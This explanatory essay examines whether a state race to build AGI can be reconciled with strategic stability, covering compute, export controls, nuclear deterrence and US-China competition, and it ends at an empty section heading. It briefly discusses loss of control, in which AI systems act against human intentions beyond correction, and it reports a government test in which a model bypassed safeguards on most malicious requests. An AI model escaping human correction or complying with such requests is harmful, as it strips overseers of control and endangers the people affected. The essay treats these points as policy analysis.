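# Whether a national push to build artificial general intelligence can be reconciled with international stability and restraint

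## What a national AGI push, international stability and restraint mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some politicians, officials and companies argue that, to stay secure, a country must have it before its rivals do. Others answer that a state-backed race to AGI could start a war, crowd out work on safety, and end with AI that nobody controls. The argument mostly concerns the United States and China, which lead the field and both have nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement is real, but some comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

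### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Researchers set quite different standards for AGI. The definition above, from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), compares AI with the best people in each kind of work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests adapted from human psychology across ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Those scores date from October 2025, and stronger models have since replaced both. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as a standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general. Google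 DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes as a starting point, treats intelligence as a continuum with stages along it.

Without a shared definition of AGI, governments racing to build it may disagree about whether anyone has succeeded. One might believe that its rival already has, while the rival, using a stricter test, thinks it has years to go.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions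 for objectives that humans set. The official term would therefore cover even a spam filter, but researchers still use the single word "superintelligence" in its older, much narrower sense.

AGI could lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. If an AI system can do part of the work of designing its successor, and the successor is better at that work, the next one arrives sooner, and so on. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could run through better algorithms, better chips, and a greater capacity to manufacture chips. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, argues that a system better than humans at general problem-solving is by definition better than humans at AI research.

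That seems right, but it leaves open how fast the loop would run. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The disagreement matters because, if an explosion is possible, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. Otherwise, the lead may not grow at all.

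As of late 2026, AI coding agents play a crucial part in building new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably an early stage of this loop. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, and many expect it within a decade. But in a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility.

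### Why so much depends on compute

Building advanced AI takes algorithms, data, skilled people and compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Governments pay special attention to compute because it is physical. Someone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick without the owner knowing, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and a large stock of chips has to come from a factory, sit in a building and draw a lot of power.

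Few countries can make the best chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the United States and its allies as their main or sole producers, and a large share comes from Taiwan. A government with influence over that supply can withhold chips from a rival. It can also use compute to control developers at home. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a state project that monopolised the necessary compute might in effect ban everyone else's largest training runs, even if no law prohibited them.

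Compute is the easiest thing to count in AI, but it is only an input to capability, which is what rivals most want to know. Two countries with the same number of chips could differ greatly in capability if one had better algorithms, and a chip count would not show the difference. Rendall and colleagues contrast AI with planes and missiles, which an adversary can count, and add that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong.

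### Three forms of national push

A national push is a sustained effort, led or backed by a state, to reach AGI before rivals. Advocates often cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme as a model, and sometimes both, although the two worked differently.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. An AGI project on that model would put development under direct government control in a single organisation, and the state would own the results. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* places this at the extreme end of a range of possible government involvement. The state could nationalise existing companies or start afresh. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere, for instance by absorbing friendly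 projects and blocking adversaries. A rival government would then have reason to wonder whether it would be treated as a friend or an adversary.

The Apollo Moon programme was also expensive and a contest with a rival power, but the government announced its goal and did most of the work in public. The equivalent for AI is a broad publicly funded programme that spreads the work among laboratories, universities and contractors. Some proposals add conditions under which the programme would stop. The closest existing example may be the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), it joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one research platform. Its declared purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

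In the remaining form, the state backs private companies. The companies own the models and earn the profits, while the government helps with things like permits, power supply, contracts and trade policy. *America's AI Action Plan* is an example. It describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and proposes to win it through faster innovation, more infrastructure and diplomacy. This kind of support counts as a push even if no official announces an AGI project. If the state is helping companies that are trying to build AGI in order to beat another country, a rival may not care much who owns the companies.

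The best-known call for a push mixes these forms. It comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that at least equals people in every kind of mental work and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds" whatever the task. The second half of that definition is much closer to superintelligence. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but they were voting on the whole document, not on this recommendation alone.

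The Commission's detailed proposals resemble the Manhattan Project less than its headline does. It asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a "DX Rating", the highest priority class in a system that puts government orders ahead of others at suppliers. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project had to work through contracts with AI companies, and that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. He is partly right, since companies such as DuPont built and ran wartime plants. But the government owned the plants and the bombs, whereas neither of the Commission's two measures requires it to own an AI model.

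However, Beijing and American critics could read the headline as easily as the contracting provisions. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, replied within a day that an AGI race was "a suicide race", because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build.

### Strategic stability and the security dilemma

Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, means that no major power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to rush a buildup against another. One of these conditions can hold without the other.

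Crisis stability holds when neither side in a confrontation thinks it would do better by shooting first. Missile submarines help because they are hard to find, and a country that expects its submarines to survive a surprise attack does not have to launch early for fear of losing them. Arms-race stability holds when, in the years before any confrontation, neither side thinks it must expand its forces quickly or fall dangerously behind. Two countries can have one kind of stability without the other. They could freeze their arsenals by treaty but keep weapons so exposed that whoever fired first in a crisis would win, or they could both have secure forces and still keep adding to them.

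AI could affect both parts. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop nearly every missile. Others doubt this, but a government that shared the fear might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. In calmer times, planners have a reason to assume the worst and build accordingly, because a rival's AI is hard to measure.

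The security dilemma underlies much of this: what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Missile defence in the 1960s is an example. The Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, which is about as defensive as a weapon can be. But American planners relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack, and they now had to consider whether enough of their missiles would get through. They responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile, so Soviet cities faced more warheads than before. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited both sides to small missile defences.

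For this to happen, each side only had to be unsure what the other would do with its new equipment, even if neither wanted a war. AGI could make that uncertainty worse because it has no obvious equivalent of an interceptor. A system that can find flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in another country's software, so a government that sincerely wants AGI for defence may have no way to prove it.

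Diplomats use "strategic stability" more loosely than strategists do. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the meeting and found that they meant different things by the phrase. In Washington it often implies reducing risk between rival powers, and the White House presented the summit largely as a set of trade deals. Beijing's version also requires the United States to respect China's "core interests", Taiwan above all. On Liu's reading, the summit's new trade board does not cover AI or advanced chips. The shared phrase therefore commits neither government to anything about crises or build-ups in AI.

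### Pacing, pauses and bans

Restraint is a deliberate limit on how fast or how far AI capability advances. Pacing slows development, for example through longer testing between models or a cap on how quickly training runs may grow. A pause stops some kind of development until a set date or until a condition is met, such as better methods of control. A ban prohibits a kind of system and has no end date, though those who impose it can lift it later.

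People often treat these as the same thing, and a politician may want more than one of them. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The pause would apply to the systems that companies are developing now, and the ban would apply to superintelligence, which nobody has built.

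A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that a court or an inspector could apply, and disputes over how to define AGI suggest that this would be hard to write. Pacing avoids a sharp line between allowed and forbidden systems, but training continues, so an outsider has to tell a permitted run from one that is slightly too large. A pause on all large runs is simpler to describe, but it is the most tempting to break if one side thinks the other is close to a decisive advantage.

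A country can adopt any of these restraints alone, but restraint between rivals usually depends on verification, the ways one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Verification guards against breakout, a secret or sudden advance in AI by a party that had agreed to hold back.

### The question

A government could combine a push for AGI with restraint. It could fund an AGI programme while accepting a limit on its speed, or build the capacity to move fast while agreeing not to use it unless a rival used its own. The dispute is over whether such combinations would let a country pursue AGI for its security without giving rivals reason to attack, race or abandon safety.

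Attack and racing correspond to the two parts of strategic stability. Safety is a separate concern for the country making the push as much as for its rivals, since either may cut back on testing to save time. The fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Rendall and colleagues regard this risk as new. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and of provoking a war, but the winner could normally expect to control its own weapons.

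A national push also has to be judged against what would happen without one. Private companies are already trying to build AGI, so declining to start a government project would not prevent it, and starting one might give the government some control over work that would have gone ahead anyway. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which considers how to make a state project safer, warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

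## The national-security argument for building AGI first

Most arguments for a national push rest on five premises, though few advocates list them:

1. AGI may come soon.
2. A country that leads in AGI could turn its lead into military and political dominance.
3. If our country does not build AGI, a rival will.
4. The rival's dominance would be worse than ours.
5. Our country can gain a lead and keep it.

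If all five hold, a country that cares about its security has a strong reason to build AGI before its rivals do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more recent version, *2028*, in 2026.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both have a financial interest in the subject. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and asks for rules that would limit their access to chips and to American models. These interests are a reason to look for outside evidence, particularly on chips, where there is plenty, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

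### Timing, the rival and its rule

Aschenbrenner predicted AGI around 2027. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, and its main evidence that progress is fast is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That shows fast progress in one field, which is some way short of AGI. But the premise is only that AGI *may* come soon. If AGI would bring dominance, even a one-in-five chance of AGI within a few years would justify a lot of preparation.

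In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government had not yet grasped what AGI would mean but would make an extraordinary effort once it did. Anthropic argues that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working near the frontier. Whether Beijing is racing to AGI is a separate and contested question.

The argument against letting a rival dominate is mostly about the Chinese Communist Party. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with robotic police and AI surveillance would need none of them and could make his rule permanent. He prefers democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes, and he does not claim to know that Western values are the right ones.

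Anthropic also cites current evidence, such as Chinese security agencies' use of facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang. It argues too that Chinese laboratories take less care with safety. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common method of getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

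These arguments count against Chinese dominance, but they do not show that American dominance would be safe. Technology that frees a dictator from relying on other people would also free a president or a chief executive. Aschenbrenner accepts this point only for chief executives. In *The Project*, another chapter of his essay, he warns that the heads of private AI companies might gain the power to overthrow the US government. His remedy is to put superintelligence under the government, whose courts and constitution have long restrained the armed forces.

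The political scientist James Fearon is less trusting in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that if AGI really conferred godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them. The more total advocates make the winner's power sound, therefore, the harder it is for them to explain why anyone should hold it.

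A planner in Beijing could also accept the argument's premises about timing, dominance and a rival's intentions, and disagree only about whose dominance would be worse. If both governments find the argument convincing, both have a reason to hurry.

### How a lead might become dominance

Aschenbrenner bases his case for dominance on automated research rather than any one weapon. Once AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of them at once, and he thinks they might produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years. Robots would then build these inventions in factories that could multiply quickly.

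Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technical lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology that he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in the dark. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion is fast enough.

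A decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the United States would not become dominant simply by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its power.

Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which limits the Gulf War's value as a guide to a war with China. Fearon offers North Korea as a comparison. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He likens war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if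 it cares more about the outcome.

To dominate China or Russia, AGI's owner would therefore have to take away their second strike, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Improving armies would not be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably remove that ability.

### Finding the weapons and stopping the missiles

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, since missile defences would only have to stop whatever survived the first attack.

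Submarines are the hardest to find. The ocean is enormous, radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help an attacker find them by combining many signals that are too weak to be useful alone: sound from underwater microphones, small disturbances that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar can pick up. Drones could then follow the submarine.

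AI could also speed up the science behind the sensors. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The newest American missile submarines, which the navy plans to use for decades, would then face sensors that the submarines' designers never expected. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but navies do have to choose submarine designs decades ahead.

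Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Finding them largely means spotting patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can review, and AI is already good at this. In the published studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the area where a truck might be, so AI could reduce the number of warheads needed by narrowing that area, even without finding the truck's exact location.

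Missile defence is difficult for different reasons. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect it, predict its path, tell it apart from decoys and hit it, and perhaps do the same for hundreds of others. AI could improve the predictions, help to identify decoys and design lighter interceptors. But attackers can usually add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors.

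AI may have its largest effect on command networks, because better hacking could delay a rival's response. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and governments have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

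### Why retaliation might survive

Fearon gives several reasons to think that nuclear retaliation would survive AGI. The most important is that an attacker would struggle to be confident that a disarming attack would work. The attack has to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and silos almost simultaneously. Thousands of pieces of equipment have to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real target. As a rough illustration, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps that all had to succeed, and each was 99.9% reliable, the attack would work only about 37% of the time. A real attacker would build in spares, and AI might make each step more reliable. But the attacker would still have to guess the odds from simulations, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

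The defender can also make the problem harder, often cheaply, by building decoy trucks, hanging netting over roads, moving its missiles at random times, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Random choices are especially useful because intelligence alone cannot predict them. If a general decides by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence has no way to detect the result until the order goes out.

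Even a perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. A country that feared such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Fearon notes that American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. In his view, AGI could guarantee protection only if it also gave its owner something like mind control over the people on the other side.

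Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes this reasoning on economic grounds. He argues that a disarming attack has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the rival wastes money by building more missiles. The same cost reductions would make it affordable to watch the oceans and roads with fleets of radar satellites. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s.

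Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cut look demanding. He estimates how much of the cost is mental work from the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing, where much of the spending goes on physical work, materials and parts. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive because of the design and testing behind them. For example, a device that helps determine which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand. Savings on such parts could close some of the gap, but this is a guess about how far savings in one industry would spread to its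 suppliers.

Speed matters at least as much as cost. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly the threatened country adapts. A rival would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going up and would have years to respond, but it might see nothing if AI got much better at analysing intelligence that the United States already collected. Deterrence is therefore most at risk if AI improves very suddenly and the improvement comes from software. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a disarming attack would probably remain extremely difficult, but they accept that a very fast takeoff could change this.

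Strategists also disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal an attack must destroy to be useful. Many academics hold that destroying 90% achieves very little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. But American governments have long planned on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could give the leading country useful leverage well before it could disarm a rival completely.

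### What a lead could still buy

A lead in AGI would be worth having even if nuclear retaliation remained possible. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect the leader to do much better in conflicts where the other side would not risk nuclear war. If the United States lost the race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a very serious loss for Taiwan or the Philippines, but preventing it is a weaker reason for a crash programme than preventing Chinese rule over the whole world. There are also other ways to defend these places, such as more missiles and better-protected bases.

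Technical superiority also does not automatically bring political control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would accept a war for that purpose. It later lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with far worse technology.

Armed forces can be slow to use what scientists invent. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Absorbing it means building factories, rewriting doctrine and training people, and each step involves officials who disagree. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new AI capability in weeks. Both could be right about different capabilities. A model that finds flaws in software might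 be useful on the day it arrives, while a network of sensors across the Pacific would take years to install. Anthropic also worries that China could put slightly weaker models to use faster than the United States uses its better ones, in which case leading in research would not be enough.

### Whether a lead can last

To keep America ahead, Anthropic emphasises chips, while Aschenbrenner emphasises algorithmic secrets. He expected American laboratories to discover better algorithms, worth as much as having ten or even 100 times as many chips, and he thought China might well get enough chips of its own.

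Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire published for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gives the same figures for a scenario that is generous to Huawei. Its middle estimate is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI made its own estimate in 2026, which was slightly under 4% for that year. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Huawei chip much less powerful.

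Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Anthropic also quotes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its controls. That ratio is smaller than the one between Nvidia and Huawei because Chinese companies supplement Huawei's chips with others that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad.

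Anthropic argues that such a lead would compound, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the remaining loopholes, but it does not explain how it converts a ratio of chips into months. By Anthropic's own account, American models were only several months ahead in May 2026 despite a huge advantage in hardware, which is a reason for caution about the estimate.

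Anthropic blames the loopholes for this. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover chip sales but not remote use.

Developers can also catch up through distillation, in which they ask a stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three are protecting their own products, but Anthropic also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. If distillation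 works as well as they fear, every model an American company sells to the public helps its rivals a little. The company could withhold its best models, but it would lose the sales that pay for its chips.

Theft of model weights would do much more damage. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily get in. Whoever stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research could skip training one and start their own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions. Important algorithms could leak even more easily, because Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain many of them in an hour-long call.

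This is his main reason for wanting a government project. He doubts that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models without help from the intelligence agencies, strict vetting of staff and physical protection for data centres. The risk of theft also means that a push without good security could make America less safe, because America would be funding its rival's AGI as well as its own. A thief with a tenth of the compute could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model, which limits the damage somewhat, so controls on chips and protection of weights work better together.

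Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient, and there is evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and that Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of the Chinese market is zero. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86% of the country's AI chips by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, says China is just one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory.

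Anthropic correctly replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, but the controls could still have added to the effort. The stronger reply is that China could become self-sufficient without reaching parity, making nearly all of its own chips and still having far fewer than it wants. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Huawei does not plan to introduce its main idea for catching up, stacking layers of circuits on top of one another, until that year.

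The chip export controls probably hold China back this decade, but they may also help it build an industry that needs no American chips in the next decade. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can accept the long-term risk, but if it takes until 2040, the lead the controls provide may run out before then.

The lead also depends on Washington keeping to its policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than the one it had allowed until then. McGuire calculated that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The think tank IFP notes that officials must refuse an export if it would divert chips from American customers, so China could get far fewer.

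### Whether a large lead makes restraint easier

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that a big lead would make AI safer. Two countries that are neck and neck have every reason to skip tests, since a delay of a few weeks might put either of them behind. A country that is well ahead can afford to stop and check whether it can control its systems. Aschenbrenner imagines a pause of six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. With a lead of several months, a pause like that could use up all of it. With the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, at least half would remain. (Whether a leader would really spend its lead this way is another matter.)

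Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty between equals, because a side that cheated for a few months might win everything. He would rather the United States build a lead first and then negotiate. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return. Anthropic makes the milder claim that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

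But the same lead gives China more to fear. IAPS expects Chinese leaders to believe that if the United States alone had superintelligence, either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. A government that believed this would have a reason to resort to sabotage or even preventive war before the gap became too wide. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for a first strike will initially be "tremendous".

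He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, arguing that the United States used its lead to create a system that limited their spread, and that no other approach has worked. But in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

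A promise from a country that is about to become dominant is also hard to believe. If the United States could soon do whatever it liked to China, Chinese leaders would have to trust it to keep its word for decades, with no way to enforce the bargain. The leading country may not want a bargain either. Pimpale doubts that a country on its way to nuclear superiority would sign a treaty that benefited only the other side. Beijing would find an earlier offer easier to believe, made while China could still refuse and keep competing. But the United States would then have to give up part of the lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to secure first.

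## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

People who argue for building AGI first assume that a rival will otherwise build it. For Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, that rival is China, but Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese government had not grasped what AGI would mean. If the Chinese government is not trying to build AGI first, an American sprint meant as a precaution might start a race that is not yet under way.

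In a race, two parties pursue the same goal, the first to reach it wins a prize, and each tends to speed up when the other does. Ordinary competition can lack most of these features. Two carmakers compete for customers, but there is no finish line, and the company in second place still sells cars. The United States and China certainly compete in AI, but it is less certain that both governments want AGI in particular, or that both think coming first is worth far more than coming second.

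### What Washington is doing

President Trump talks about AI as a race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

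These remarks leave unclear what would count as winning. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares the contest to the space race, but that race had a definite goal, which was to reach the Moon. The Plan's goal is to have the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem without ever building AGI, and it could later lose that lead. The Plan's measures would all help a company trying to build AGI, but none is a programme to build it.

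The Genesis Mission looks more like a national project on paper. Trump's executive order of November 2025 called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The work is much narrower than the comparison suggests, because the Department of Energy's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. AI that does good research in physics or chemistry might eventually help improve AI too, but only as a side effect.

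The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the administration's main response to safety concerns. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn the promises into law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

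The companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

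Outside auditors could make American AI safer, particularly if they publish what they find, but they would not slow development. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day, Trump backed the construction of more data centres.

All this is state support for private companies, which falls short of a government AGI project. Washington has set no date for AGI and does not own the leading models. Several of the companies do want to build AGI, and OpenAI's founders wrote that aim into its charter. The government is also getting closer to them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were consulting Google and OpenAI about when to release their next models, according to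 Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). A planner in Beijing could reasonably treat the companies and the government as one programme.

The same planner would have trouble explaining the chip sales. By May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. That seems right, since a government convinced that the first AGI would settle the balance of power would hardly sell its rival the means to catch up. The administration appears to want the lead, but also better relations with Beijing and the government's share of the revenue from the sales.

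### What Beijing is doing

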